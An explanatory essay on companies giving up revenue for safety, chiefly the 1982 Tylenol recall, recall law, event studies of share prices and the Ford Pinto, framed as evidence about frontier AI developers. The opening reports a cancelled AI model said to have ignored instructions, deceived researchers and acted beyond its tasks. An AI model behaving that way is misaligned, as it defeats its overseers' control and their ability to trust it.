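# Companies that gave up revenue over safety, and what they show about frontier AI developers

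## Which decisions count as a firm giving up revenue for safety?

A firm gives up revenue for safety when it stops selling a product, or never starts, because the product could hurt people. The best-known case is Johnson & Johnson's recall of the painkiller Tylenol in 1982, after someone put cyanide in capsules on shop shelves. More recently, in September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, an AI model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

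People argue over such cases because they might help predict how AI developers will behave. Tobacco companies kept selling cigarettes for decades after their own researchers had linked smoking to cancer, and asbestos manufacturers kept selling insulation that they knew could kill the workers who handled it. Guest (2026) applies that record to AI in *We've been here before!*, arguing that companies have lied many times to sell products and that there is no reason to assume AI companies are different. If Guest is right, a developer with a dangerous and profitable model will release it.

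The other side points to past restraint. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), lists dozens of technologies that people delayed or dropped, among them nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. AI Impacts collects similar cases in its *Resisted technological temptations project* and records how much value each decision gave up and why, hoping to predict how attitudes to dangerous AI will affect its development. Most of these decisions belonged to governments, regulators or scientific communities, though, and a government that abandons a weapon gives up no sales revenue. Maas also concedes that AI lacks some features that made earlier restraint easier, such as a long development period with an uncertain payoff and no profitable products along the way. Cases in which a company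 had a product it could have sold are closer to an AI developer's situation.

### Recalls, withdrawals and products that never ship

*What Is (and Isn’t) a Product Recall?* (Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, 2024) reviews some 500 academic and official documents and finds that regulators, managers and researchers use "recall" in conflicting ways. It defines a recall broadly, as an organisation's actions, "legally mandated or voluntary", to keep consumers from using goods that have a safety defect or break a regulation. In practice, the firm repairs, replaces or refunds units that customers already own. In a withdrawal, the firm stops selling the product but does not ask for units back. Britain's Food Standards Agency makes roughly the same distinction. If a government or court ordered the removal, it is a compelled withdrawal.

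Recall law covers physical goods and not services, as Astvansh and colleagues point out, so it fits AI badly. It does cover software inside a product. When Tesla fixed an Autopilot defect in its cars over the internet in 2021, the US car safety regulator reminded the company that it had to file a recall notice. But a frontier AI developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, mostly sells a service. Customers pay for a chatbot subscription or for metered access that lets them build the model into their own software. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported in November 2025 that about 80% of revenue at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, came from businesses. The developer trains and tests a model, then opens access to it over the internet, and can later close that access.

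Discussing AI therefore requires three more terms. A withheld product is one that a firm decides not to sell even though it is ready or nearly ready for sale, like GPT-6.1 Astra. In a restricted release, the firm supplies selected customers but not the general public. Internal use is a developer's own use of a model it has not released, for instance to write code or run experiments. Internal use can still make a withheld model worth a lot of money to its developer.

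### What "voluntary" means in a recall

Nearly all recalls of American consumer products are "voluntary". Silverman (2014), in *CPSC Poised to Change Voluntary Recall Process*, explains that the word means only that the manufacturer agrees to the recall and negotiates its terms with the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). The CPSC is the federal agency responsible for thousands of types of household and leisure goods.

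The Consumer Product Safety Commission usually seeks an agreement with a firm before trying to order a recall, because ordering one is slow, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act*. The agency can generally order a recall only after an administrative hearing, and the firm can then challenge the order in federal court. *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), a GAO audit for Congress, reports that the agency had 1,000 active investigations into product defects between 2016 and 2019, and that 131 of them ended in voluntary action by the firm. The agency had brought six cases for mandatory recalls since 2010. Most took more than a year, and one took almost seven years. A product stays on sale during the case unless the agency wins a separate court order.

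A voluntary recall may follow considerable pressure. The law requires a firm to tell the CPSC immediately about a defect that could create a substantial hazard. If the firm then refuses to act, the agency can warn the public in a press release. One commissioner told GAO of a concern that such releases could be used as leverage in negotiations. The agency also offers an incentive to recall quickly. Under the Fast Track programme in its *Recall Handbook*, staff skip the preliminary finding that a product has a hazardous defect if the company recalls it quickly. Still, a company willing to fight could often have kept selling for another year or more, so agreeing to a recall does count, to some extent, as giving up revenue for safety.

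Other regulators rarely use compulsion either. Astvansh and colleagues counted 25,450 vehicle recalls between 1966 and 2021, and the car safety regulator classed 21% of them as "influenced" by it. The Food and Drug Administration, which has no power to compel drug recalls, put 0.34% of the recalls it handled from 2002 to 2020 in the "mandated" or "influenced" categories. The rest cannot be assumed to be free choices, because a firm that expects the regulator to act may recall a product before there is any influence to record.

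The pressure also changes from year to year. Arnold & Porter's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls and Recent Enforcement Actions* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the CPSC had one of five possible commissioners, a budget request for 459 staff, compared with about 545 in 2024, and a pending proposal to move its work into the health department. A firm that recalls a heater in 2026 probably has less to fear from the agency than it did in 2019. AI developers had even less to fear in late 2025, when CBS News reported that Congress had passed no law requiring them to test their models for safety.

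### Five tests

Five tests separate strong cases of restraint from weak ones: how much the decision cost relative to the firm's size, how voluntary it was, whether it came before or after anyone was harmed, how long it lasted, and whether it reduced the danger.

Cost has to be measured as a share of annual sales or profit, because the dollar amount alone can be misleading. A loss of $50 million would ruin many manufacturers, while a company with $100 billion in annual sales takes in that much in under five hours. The cost includes both money the firm pays out and forgone revenue, the sales it would have made had it not acted. Forgone revenue is much harder to estimate. Astvansh and colleagues cite a 1989 estimate for a recall of 1.5 million small cars that put the direct costs between $32.8 million and $52.8 million, and the lost sales between $1 million and $98 million.

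It also matters whether the firm itself would have earned the money, since a firm that cancels a product nobody would have bought gives up no revenue. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* covers geoengineering, nuclear power and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. Society gave up benefits worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more in these cases, but AI Impacts could not tell whether the actors who held back might have captured closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. It calls this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that the cases demonstrate strong resistance to temptation.

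A firm's decision to give up revenue for safety may be forced by a court order, influenced by lawsuits, angry customers or the hope of heading off a new law, or made without any outsider asking for it. Motives are hard to judge from outside. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown in AI development and pledged that Anthropic would take some steps alone; Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk appeared to agree. The Talking Points Memo column *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* cautiously welcomed this but acknowledged the suspicion that the companies were financially overextended or wanted to avoid stricter regulation. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects the related charge that the companies' warnings are a ploy, arguing that researchers with no company ties are just as worried and that Amodei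 was already discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic existed. This is decent evidence that the warnings are sincere, but neither it nor a pledge shows whether a sincere executive will turn down sales.

A decision counts even if the firm had mixed motives. Firms recall products out of responsibility, to limit their legal liability, or both. To predict what another firm will do, we need to know whether it will face the pressure that led the first one to act.

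Applying the timing test requires the date on which the firm learned of the danger, which can be long before the announcement. Astvansh and colleagues trace a 2018 recall of nearly a million Toyota Priuses with faulty wiring. Toyota became aware of a problem in February and decided on the recall on August 30. Acting before anyone gets hurt is harder, since there are no victims in the news and the engineers may be wrong. It may also be the only kind of restraint that helps with the worst AI risks. AI Impacts notes that two nuclear plants are about twice as dangerous as one, but that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world.

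How much revenue a firm gives up depends partly on how long it withholds the product. During a three-month delay, many customers will wait and most of the revenue will still arrive later, whereas a firm that leaves the market for good loses that revenue permanently.

A firm can give up revenue without removing the danger. Recalled goods often stay in people's homes. The CPSC judges recalls by the share of units that firms have repaired, replaced or refunded, a measure GAO criticised because people may throw a cheap product away instead. Rivals can also supply what the firm stopped supplying, so that the danger remains. With AI, the danger can also come from internal use, because a model that acts beyond its assigned tasks can do so on its developer's own systems, whether or not the public ever gets access.

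### The tests on an invented recall

Suppose a heater company has annual sales of $500 million and a profit of $50 million. One model accounts for $40 million of the sales and $8 million of the profit. Engineers discover that its switch can overheat. Customers have reported nine scorched carpets and no injuries. The company recalls all 300,000 heaters that contain the switch, offers refunds of $50, and takes the model off sale for six months while it designs a new switch. A third of the owners claim the refund.

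The cost depends on what the disappointed shoppers do. They might all buy from rivals, or half might buy another heater with the same profit margin from the same company.

| | All lost buyers go to rivals | Half buy another of the firm's heaters |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | $5 million | $5 million |
| Notices and shipping | $1 million | $1 million |
| Profit on lost sales | $4 million | $2 million |
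| Total cost | $10 million | $8 million |
| Total cost as a share of annual profit | 20% | 16% |
| Forgone revenue | $20 million | $10 million |
| Forgone revenue as a share of annual sales | 4% | 2% |

Either way this is a real sacrifice, and the company made it before anyone was injured. The decision does less well on the other tests. If CPSC staff had called a month earlier and mentioned a press release, the recall would still have been legally voluntary, but the company would have had much less choice. Sales stopped for only six months. Customers never returned two thirds of the faulty heaters, and some of those are still plugged in. If rivals buy their switches from the same supplier, shoppers who bought a rival's heater instead faced the same hazard.

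If the model had been selling badly and the company had already planned to drop it, the recall would have cost the company almost no profit. The recall would then be poor evidence of what the company would do with a bestseller.

### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

Counting the famous cases on each side can't show how often firms put safety first. To calculate that rate, we would need a count of every occasion on which a firm knew of a danger and had to choose between safety and revenue, and nobody has one.

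The cases that become famous are a tiny, unrepresentative sample. Astvansh and colleagues found an average of four Wall Street Journal articles a year about recalls, while the US Consumer Product Safety Commission alone coordinated 259 voluntary recalls in the 2019 fiscal year. Firms carry out many recalls without announcing them to the wider public. Academic research is also skewed. *Product Recall*, by Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, found that marketing scholars had studied mainly cars, food and consumer goods, and only in the United States.

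Companies' own incentives skew the selection further. Firms have good reason to publicise what they give up for safety and to keep quiet about known hazards they go on selling, which makes restraint look more common than it is. But a company that drops a risky product in the laboratory usually has no reason to tell anyone. Maas argues on Verfassungsblog that people therefore underestimate restraint, because technologies that nobody built end up as footnotes or leave no record. Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out. The tobacco record is also selective, since much of what the public knows about it came out through lawsuits that most industries have never faced.

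Official data help only a little. The 131 voluntary actions from 1,000 CPSC investigations don't establish that firms act 13% of the time, because the other 869 investigations may include some that were still open and some of products that turned out to be safe. Regulators' files can show how early firms acted in recalls, but they contain much less about defects that firms found and kept to themselves.

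## What did the 1982 Tylenol recall cost, and how voluntary was it?

In October 1982 Johnson & Johnson recalled 31 million bottles of Tylenol capsules after seven people near Chicago died from capsules containing cyanide. Business schools still teach the recall as a model of putting customers before profit, and it deserves much of that reputation, because James Burke, the chairman, spent about $100 million on it without a federal order. But customers and shops had already begun to abandon Tylenol, and the company was large enough to absorb the cost.

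Johnson & Johnson was then a health care group with annual sales of $5.4 billion and about 150 subsidiaries. One of these, McNeil Consumer Products, made Tylenol, a brand of the painkiller acetaminophen (called paracetamol in Europe). Moore (1982) interviewed the executives for Fortune within weeks of the deaths and reported in *The fight to save Tylenol* that the brand had 35% of a $1 billion American market for painkillers. It brought in an estimated 7% of the group's sales and 15% to 20% of its profit. McNeil's managers had expected Tylenol's market share to pass 50% by 1986.

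### From the first deaths to the national recall

On the morning of 30 September, Edmund Donoghue, the deputy chief medical examiner of Cook County, confirmed that cyanide in Extra-Strength Tylenol capsules was killing people in the Chicago area. He contacted McNeil before telling the press. According to a Chicago Tribune investigation carried by Windy City Word, McNeil's executives asked whether it was premature to name Tylenol. Donoghue asked them to suggest something better, and they admitted they couldn't.

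The company first recalled 93,000 bottles from the batch that had killed four of the victims, then another 171,000 after investigators traced a later death to capsules from McNeil's second plant, in Texas. Together these were less than 1% of the bottles it recalled the following Tuesday. The Texas discovery was good news for Johnson & Johnson because nobody could easily have poisoned capsules at both factories, so the poisoner had almost certainly tampered with bottles after they reached the Chicago area. The company also stopped making capsules while its executives debated what to do.

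Police found the seventh victim on the evening of Friday 1 October, and the next morning Mayor Jane Byrne banned the sale of Tylenol in Chicago. Johnson & Johnson was willing to accept a ban on the Extra-Strength capsules but opposed the full ban because it would also stop hospitals from using Tylenol 3, a widely prescribed painkiller. Byrne refused to narrow the ban.

By Monday 4 October, Burke was arguing for a recall of all Extra-Strength capsules. At meetings in Washington that day, the FBI and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised against rushing into one. Burke told Moore that the FBI feared a recall would show the poisoner that one person could make a major corporation give in, while the FDA thought it might cause more public anxiety than it relieved. On Tuesday, news came of an apparent copycat poisoning in California, with strychnine in Tylenol capsules. The FDA then agreed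 that Burke had to act, and Johnson & Johnson recalled every Tylenol capsule in the country. It sent out 450,000 notices and offered to exchange capsules for tablets, which stayed on sale.

### What the company gave up

Moore reported that the company estimated the recall's cost at $100 million before tax. Most of it went on buying bottles back from shops and customers and shipping them to disposal points. TIME's *Tylenol's Miracle Comeback* (1983) put the cost at $50 million after tax, which is consistent with the company's estimate. Third-quarter earnings fell to 51 cents a share, from 78 cents a year earlier.

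Other estimates ran from $40 million to $150 million. Barry (1986), in *McNeilab, Inc. v. North River Ins. Co*, a federal court ruling on whether insurers had to pay for the recall, also put the cost at roughly $100 million. Some of that money may have gone to marketing. The Los Angeles Times' *Tylenol Maker Faces Difficult Task to Rescue Product* reported that the publicity campaign cost "more than $100 million", and the judge listed consumer surveys, advertising and new packaging, along with the recall, among the company's responses to the deaths.

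Johnson & Johnson later sued nine of its insurers to recover the money, and lost. It had once carried recall insurance but had dropped it as too expensive. Barry found that hardly anyone at the company had believed the remaining policies covered a recall until lawyers looked for a way to claim. So when Burke spent the money in October 1982, the company did not expect to get it back.

Sales of Tylenol products initially fell by 80%. That matches the fall in market share, which TIME reported as 35% to 7%, followed by a recovery to nearly 29% by October 1983. The Windy City Word gives similar figures of 37%, 7% and 30%. The Los Angeles Times reported an early drop of only 25% in two weeks, but it was counting shops' orders for capsules. If the share recovered in a straight line over the year, Tylenol lost an average of 17 percentage points of a $1.2 billion market, or about $200 million in sales.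 This estimate is rough, but it is probably closer to the truth than the forecasts of late 1982, when some analysts thought Tylenol would be lucky to make half of the $500 million in sales it had expected for 1983.

Most of that $200 million was not revenue the company chose to give up, because the poisonings had frightened customers away before the recall. In the company's first surveys, 61% of respondents said they were unlikely to buy Extra-Strength capsules in future, and 50% said the same about Tylenol tablets, which nobody had poisoned and the company never recalled. Investors also reacted to the deaths, and the share price fell seven points from 46 within days. The economist Mark Mitchell later estimated that shareholders lost far more than the recall cost. The recall probably cost the company about the $100 million it spent directly, minus the value of bottles that would have gone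 unsold anyway.

Burke thought the group's size had made the decision easier. He told Moore that the choices "would have been much tougher" if Tylenol had been a separate company, and that even within the group it had been hard to convince McNeil's people that headquarters did not care about the cost. By Moore's figures, Tylenol made up 7% of group sales, or about $380 million a year. The profit figures below are rough and assume that the group earned about as much in each quarter as in the third quarter of 1981.

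| | Johnson & Johnson | A separate Tylenol company |
|---|---|---|
| Recall cost before tax ($100 million), as a share of annual sales | 2% | 26% |
| Recall cost after tax ($50 million), as a share of annual profit | 9% | 43–58% |
| Sales lost in the first year ($200 million), as a share of annual sales | 4% | 54% |

A separate company would have had to find that money with most of its income gone. It might still have recalled the capsules, but it would have risked its survival, while Johnson & Johnson risked one bad quarter and a valuable brand.

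### How much choice Burke had

In Moore's account, Burke favoured the recall before the FDA did but announced it only after the agency agreed. The FDA advised caution on Monday and agreed to a recall on Tuesday, when only the FBI seems to have still been opposed. A year later, TIME told what is the usual story, in which Burke overrode the government, against the advice of federal agents and some colleagues. The Windy City Word account contradicts both versions, as it has the FDA pushing for a nationwide recall of Extra-Strength capsules in the first days. Officials within the agency may have disagreed, or changed their minds more than once. The evidence that the FDA opposed a recall also comes largely from Burke, who had an interest in the story.

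Local officials were pushing hard for a recall. Tyrone Fahner, the Illinois attorney general, led the investigation and told the public to stop taking Tylenol and to throw it away or bag it up. When Burke called to offer help, Fahner asked him only to pull all the product from the shelves. Burke took a few days to agree. By then Chicago had banned sales, and shops elsewhere were removing Tylenol on their own. A photograph published with Moore's article shows a clerk in New York City clearing it from a pharmacy's shelves on 30 September, the day the news broke. Some pharmacies removed every Tylenol product and others only the Extra-Strength capsules, according to Drug Topics' *Amid tampering crisis, magazine urges caution*. Many of the bottles Johnson & Johnson bought back would not have been sold that autumn even if Burke had refused.

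The company also had legal reasons to recall Tylenol, although the FDA could not order a recall. In the insurance case, the company admitted that it would have been negligent or even grossly negligent if it had left Tylenol on the market and more people had died. Barry added that criminal charges might have followed. The company had a strong business reason to act as well. Tylenol's brand value, the future profit the company expected because customers trusted the name, was enormous, and the company stood to lose much of it if people kept associating the capsules with death. Wayne Nelson, a former head of McNeil, told Moore that Tylenol would lead the market even if it won back only half of its customers.

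Burke testified that both moral and business considerations had motivated the recall, and the company's lawyer told the court that preventing more deaths was the principal factor. These statements are better evidence than most corporate statements about motive because they hurt the company's insurance claim. The insurance covered costs arising from legal liability, and the judge relied on the moral motive in ruling that the recall costs did not arise that way. But Johnson & Johnson was also fighting lawsuits over the seven deaths and denying any liability for them, so its lawyers could hardly have argued that fear of liability had driven the recall.

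The recall was also easier to make because the company had done nothing wrong. A carmaker that recalls cars with faulty brakes admits its own mistake. Johnson & Johnson was recalling a good product that a criminal had poisoned, and 87% of the Tylenol users it surveyed understood that the manufacturer was not responsible. David Collins, who ran the response at McNeil, later said that people would believe this only if it came from the FDA. The company's innocence was not obvious in the first two days, however. McNeil at first denied having any cyanide on its premises, then had to tell reporters the next morning that it used cyanide to test raw materials. An inspector later found the cyanide in three unlocked laboratories that more than 1,000 people could enter. FDA tests eventually showed that it did not match the poison in the capsules.

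All this left little doubt that the company would withdraw the capsules around Chicago, but it had far more freedom over the scale of the recall. It could have recalled the bottles in Illinois alone, or only the Extra-Strength capsules, or waited for a death outside the region, and cited the FBI's advice in its defense. Barry noted that the company had several options and seems to have picked the most expensive. The national part of the recall is therefore the best evidence that Burke gave up money for safety, and it accounted for most of the cost.

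### Whether the recall made people safer

The company acted after the seven deaths but before anyone knew whether more poisoned bottles were out there. Johnson & Johnson helped test the returned medicine, checking over 10 million capsules at a site near Chicago. On 21 October an employee found cyanide in a bottle that a customer had returned to a Chicago supermarket; 11 of its 50 capsules were poisoned. Four days later McNeil found another poisoned bottle, which a woman in the suburb of Wheaton had bought on 29 September, the day the first victims died. Investigators identified eight poisoned bottles in total, three of which surfaced after the deaths.

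Removing those three bottles from circulation may well have saved lives. Local officials deserve part of the credit, since the woman in Wheaton had handed her bottle to the police, as they had asked people to do. The tens of millions of bottles from the rest of the country mattered much less, because all eight cyanide bottles came from the Chicago area. Burke could not have known that on 5 October, when there was a suspected strychnine case in California, and it would be unfair to fault the national recall because the danger proved to be local. But the most expensive part of the recall prevented little identifiable harm, except perhaps by reassuring people or denying copycats an easy target.

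Capsules were off the market for only about ten weeks. They returned in packages with three seals: glued flaps on the box, a plastic band around the cap and foil across the mouth of the bottle. Collins said the company had been considering such measures for years before the poisonings. Rivals had meanwhile filled some of the gap. The maker of Anacin-3, another brand of acetaminophen, ran both its plants around the clock. Its bottles were presumably as easy to tamper with as Tylenol's, so switching brands gave customers little protection at first. That changed as the rest of the industry adopted seals, partly because Cook County and then other authorities required them. The new packaging probably protected more people than the recall did.

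### The second poisoning, in 1986

The seals protected the bottle, but anyone could still pull a capsule apart and refill it. Tablets did not have this weakness, though they were less lucrative. In 1982 an Extra-Strength capsule sold for about five and a half cents, a penny more than the equivalent tablet, and a Merrill Lynch analyst told Moore that the switch to capsules explained much of the growth in spending on headache pills. Burke later said that after the 1982 deaths the company had decided to seal the bottles, wait for a way to seal the capsules themselves, and encourage customers to move gradually to "caplets", which are solid, capsule-shaped tablets.

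In February 1986 Diane Elsroth, aged 23, died after taking a Tylenol capsule from a sealed bottle that had just been opened in Yonkers, New York. Investigators soon found a second poisoned bottle nearby. All three of its seals were intact, and it came from a different batch and factory, as the Los Angeles Times' *Cyanide Found in 2nd Tylenol Bottle; Warning Issued* reported. Thousands of shops in at least 34 states took the product off their shelves, again without waiting for the manufacturer. About a week after learning of the death, Johnson & Johnson announced that it would stop making any non-prescription medicine in capsule form, according to The Press' *Pain-killer sales stopped* (1986).

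Capsules brought in about a third of Tylenol's $525 million in annual sales, so the company was withdrawing products worth around $175 million a year, or 3% of group revenue. It probably lost only part of this, because it urged customers to buy caplets instead. Before the company gave up capsules, one investment analyst predicted that the poisoning would cost it at least $50 million in sales.

Ending capsule sales was better than the 1982 recall in two ways: it was permanent, and it removed the weakness that both poisoners had exploited. But it came three years late. Johnson & Johnson had known since 1982 that a stranger could kill customers by poisoning capsules, and it had a safer product to sell instead, yet it kept selling capsules until another customer died. Burke told McNeil's staff in 1982 that he did not care what it cost to fix the problem. If he meant it, the company could have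 stopped selling capsules then.

SmithKline, a rival drug company, would have found it harder to give up capsules. Its cold remedy Contac brought in about $50 million in sales, half of its over-the-counter business, and its slow-release formula worked best in a capsule. TIME's *Capsule Terror* reported that it was unclear whether SmithKline would abandon capsules too. A firm can give up a dangerous product much more easily if it can sell its customers a safe substitute.

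### Whether the credo explains it

Johnson & Johnson officially attributes its response in 1982 to its credo, a statement of principles written in 1943 by Robert Wood Johnson, whose family had founded the company. The credo puts the company's duty to the patients, doctors and parents who use its products first, and its duty to shareholders last. Burke and other executives talked about it in interviews while they were relaunching Tylenol. The company still has the credo, so if it was the main cause, we should expect similar behaviour in later cases.

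McNeil handled later cases quite differently. In 2008 it found that some tablets of Motrin, its ibuprofen brand, did not dissolve properly. Instead of announcing a recall, it sent contractors into shops in 2009 to pose as customers and buy up the tablets. They bought about 88,000, according to Retro Report, a documentary news organisation. McNeil told neither consumers nor regulators what the contractors were doing, and the episode became known as the phantom recall. The faulty tablets were much less dangerous than cyanide, but an open recall would also have cost much less than the one in 1982. The Christian Science Monitor's *With Tylenol recall 2010, a corporate icon stumbles* (2010) contrasted Burke's six days with another slow response by McNeil, which was still widening a recall to more medicines after reports of nausea. The Tan Sheet's *McNeil Expands Tylenol Recall As FDA Criticizes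 Firm's Response To AERs* reported that the FDA had criticised how the firm reacted to early signs of contaminated packaging.

The dispute over talc is far more serious. Moore writes that in 1982 Johnson & Johnson still resented 1973 press reports of asbestos in its baby powder, and calls the reports misleading. In 2018 a Reuters investigation of internal documents found that the company's talc had sometimes tested positive for small amounts of asbestos between the 1970s and the early 2000s, and that the company had not told regulators or the public. Johnson & Johnson maintains that its talc was safe and free of asbestos. In 2020, facing thousands of lawsuits from people with cancer, it stopped selling talc-based baby powder in the United States and Canada, and blamed falling demand and misinformation. It let shops there sell their remaining stock and continued sales in the rest of the world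 until 2023.

The credo was in force in all of these cases, so it cannot by itself explain why the company behaved so well in 1982. Circumstances that year were more favourable to a recall. The cyanide killed people within hours, the deaths were covered on national television, everyone agreed on the cause, and an outsider was to blame. With talc, any harm would take decades to appear, the evidence was open to dispute, and a recall would have looked like an admission in a huge number of lawsuits. The Motrin defect was McNeil's own fault, and the public didn't know about it, so the company could hope to fix it unnoticed.

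Leadership also changed when Burke retired in 1989, and one company's history isn't enough to separate a chairman's effect from that of the circumstances. Some signs suggest that Burke mattered. McNeil's managers worked under the same credo in 1982, yet Burke had to persuade them to ignore the cost, and some colleagues opposed the recall altogether. But Burke was also in charge between 1982 and 1986, when the company kept selling capsules it knew were vulnerable. The circumstances probably made some kind of recall almost certain, while Burke's judgement probably made it national and a few days earlier than it would have been under a more cautious chairman.

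## Does a firm gain or lose money by acting early on a dangerous product?

There is only weak evidence that firms generally gain money by acting early on a dangerous product. Tylenol won back most of its customers within a year of the poisonings, and people often cite it as proof that putting safety first is good business. If that were generally true, any competently run company would pull a dangerous product out of self-interest, whatever its credo. But share prices usually dip when a firm announces a recall, and researchers disagree about whether acting early makes the dip smaller. Companies also announce fewer recalls when shareholders can't easily sue the managers.

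### When acting pays

Suppose a firm discovers that one of its products is dangerous and nobody else knows yet. A simple inequality, meant only as an illustration, describes when the firm would do better financially by acting than by carrying on:

q(D + B) > G(1 − r)

The right side is the cost of acting. G is the profit the firm gives up plus the cost of any recall, and r is the share of G that the firm later recovers, for example because customers wait for a safe version. The left side is the expected cost of continuing to sell the product. q is the chance that continued sales cause harm that people trace to the firm, D is the damages and penalties the firm would then pay, and B is the brand value it would lose. B should include only losses that acting would prevent. If customers will leave as soon as they learn of the defect, whether from the firm or from someone else, acting early doesn't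 prevent that loss.

The table applies this to the Tylenol recall, with all amounts after tax.

| Term | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| G, profit given up | $50 million | Published: TIME's figure for the recall. Assumed: frightened customers would have bought few capsules anyway |
| r, share recovered | 0 | Assumed |
| D, damages and penalties | $50 million | Assumed |
| B, brand value lost | $200 million | Assumed: two years of Tylenol's profit, which Moore's figures put very roughly at $100 million a year |

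On these numbers the recall made financial sense if q was above 20%, because 20% of $250 million is $50 million. To justify it financially, Burke would have had to think there was at least a one-in-five chance of another death from capsules the company had chosen to leave on sale. The chance was probably above 20% around Chicago and, as it turned out, much lower in the rest of the country. The threshold also depends heavily on B, the number we know least about. If B was $400 million, the threshold falls to 11%.

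Bromiley and Marcus (1989), in *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, made a more detailed calculation of the same kind for a company that sells 1.5 million defective cars. They took most of their numbers from the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. In 1981 dollars, fixing the tank before sale would have cost $11 to $23 a car, or $16.5 million to $34.5 million. Delaying the launch by five to eight months to make the change would have cost another $12.4 million to $20.1 million in profit. A federal investigation had counted 27 deaths and 24 serious injuries, and Bromiley and Marcus estimated that lawsuits over the deaths and injuries would cost Ford $23.6 million to $33.6 million.

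If lawsuits had been the only penalty, the company would have come out $5.3 million to $21 million ahead by selling the dangerous car, even though people had died and everyone knew which car was responsible.

A recall changes the result, since Bromiley and Marcus put its direct cost at $34 million to $151 million, including lost sales. But the prospect of a recall deters the company only if managers think its probability is above the break-even point, which was 14% to 16%. Between 1981 and 1987 the car safety regulator asked American manufacturers for 29 recalls and got any recall in only seven cases, covering 11% of the vehicles or parts involved. The chance that a risky design choice ends in a recall must be lower still, because the regulator never hears about many defects. The calculation leaves out lasting damage to Ford's reputation, which might have changed the result, but it gives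 little reason to think the market and the courts would reliably have stopped the Pinto.

### How an event study works

Nobody can observe B directly, so economists look at share prices instead. An event study estimates what a piece of news cost shareholders by comparing a share's return with the return expected without the news. Zhao, Li and Flynn (2013), in *The financial impact of product recall announcements in China*, set out the usual procedure:

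1. Find the day on which the news came out, and call it day 0.
2. Take an earlier period without the news (they used 120 trading days, ending shortly before the announcement) and fit a line that relates the share's daily return to the market's: R = a + bM.
3. Use that line and the market's actual movement to predict the share's return around day 0.
4. Subtract the prediction from what the share really did. The difference is the abnormal return. Add it up over the chosen days.
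5. Average over all the recalls in the sample, and test whether the average is bigger than the shares' ordinary ups and downs would produce.

Suppose a is zero, b is 1.2 and the market rises 1% on the day of a recall. The share should have risen 1.2%. If it fell 0.8%, the abnormal return is −2%, which is a loss of $200 million for a company worth $10 billion.

An event study works only if the news was a surprise and nothing else happened to the company that day, and neither is a safe assumption. Bromiley and Marcus found that in 64% of the car recalls they studied, the Wall Street Journal carried another story about the same company on the same day. If investors expect a recall, part of the loss is already in the share price before the announcement. For example, if they think a recall is 70% likely, the price will already have fallen by 70% of the loss, and the event study will measure only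 the remaining 30%.

Event studies of recalls are also hard to interpret, because investors learn from a recall announcement both that the product is defective and that the firm is dealing with it. If the share price falls, the news was bad, but the firm might have done even worse by keeping quiet. An event study can't measure what would have happened to the same company if it had hidden the defect.

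### What recalls cost shareholders

Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) started this debate with *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*. Across 116 car recalls between 1967 and 1981, they found an average abnormal return of −0.81% from the day before the announcement to the day after. They also studied drug recalls, and in both industries shareholders lost more than the direct cost of the recall. They found this reassuring because it suggested that stock market losses were already large enough to deter companies from making hazardous products.

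Hoffer and colleagues (1988) challenged this result. They reanalysed the car recalls from 1975 to 1981 that Jarrell and Peltzman had studied, reclassifying some and correcting what they saw as errors of method. According to Zhao and colleagues, the reanalysis found "little evidence" of a significant effect on the recalling firm.

Bromiley and Marcus then examined 91 major car recalls that the Wall Street Journal had not hinted at in the previous year. Shares fell by an abnormal 0.64% over the day before the announcement and the day itself, close to the original finding. But they rebounded by 1.11% about a week later, beyond the period Jarrell and Peltzman had examined. The drop was statistically significant in only one of the study's four periods, 1977–78, when the regulator was enforcing the law vigorously. Chrysler, then close to bankruptcy, accounted for much of it. In about 40% of the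 recalls, the company's shares did better than expected. For a company of Ford's size, 0.64% came to about $27 million, less than even the low estimate of the direct cost of a Pinto-sized recall.

Bromiley and Marcus acknowledge that the rebound may be a fluke. But a manager who followed a few recalls would have had trouble noticing any punishment.

More recent recalls look costlier on average. Bernon, Bastl and colleagues (2018), in *Product recalls*, collected 296 announcements from around the world between 2005 and 2014 and found an average abnormal return of −1.87% over three days, or $363 million per recall. The median was only −0.22%, or $56 million, so a small number of disasters account for most of the average. Recalls of products that could kill or badly injure people cost shareholders 6.7%, compared with 1.1% where the likely injury was minor or temporary and 0.5% where the product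 only broke a rule. Drug companies lost 4.6% on average and carmakers 0.8%, partly because a third of the drug recalls were in the most dangerous class, compared with only four of the 150 car recalls.

Tylenol was one of the disasters. *The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital* (Mitchell, 1989) found that Johnson & Johnson's shareholders lost far more in 1982 than the direct costs could explain, and that other makers of painkillers lost money too. Press figures allow a rough check. If the $50 million after-tax cost explains the 27-cent drop in quarterly earnings per share, the company had about 185 million shares, and a seven-dollar fall in the share price cut the company's market value by about $1.3 billion.

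Mitchell attributes the gap to lost brand value. He was testing the theory that customers pay extra for a name they trust, and that a firm that disappoints them loses that extra income for years. If the theory is right, firms with weaker brands should lose less, and Mitchell found that they did in later poisonings of other companies' painkillers. Of the later cases, only the 1986 Tylenol poisonings led to significant stock-market losses.

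For a leading brand, then, B may be far larger than any other term in the inequality. If another death had cost Johnson & Johnson a further $1.3 billion, the recall would have been worth it even if the chance of another death was only 4%. Mitchell's result is good evidence of how much the company had at stake, but most of the loss he measured came from the poisonings themselves, so we can't use it to estimate how much the recall saved.

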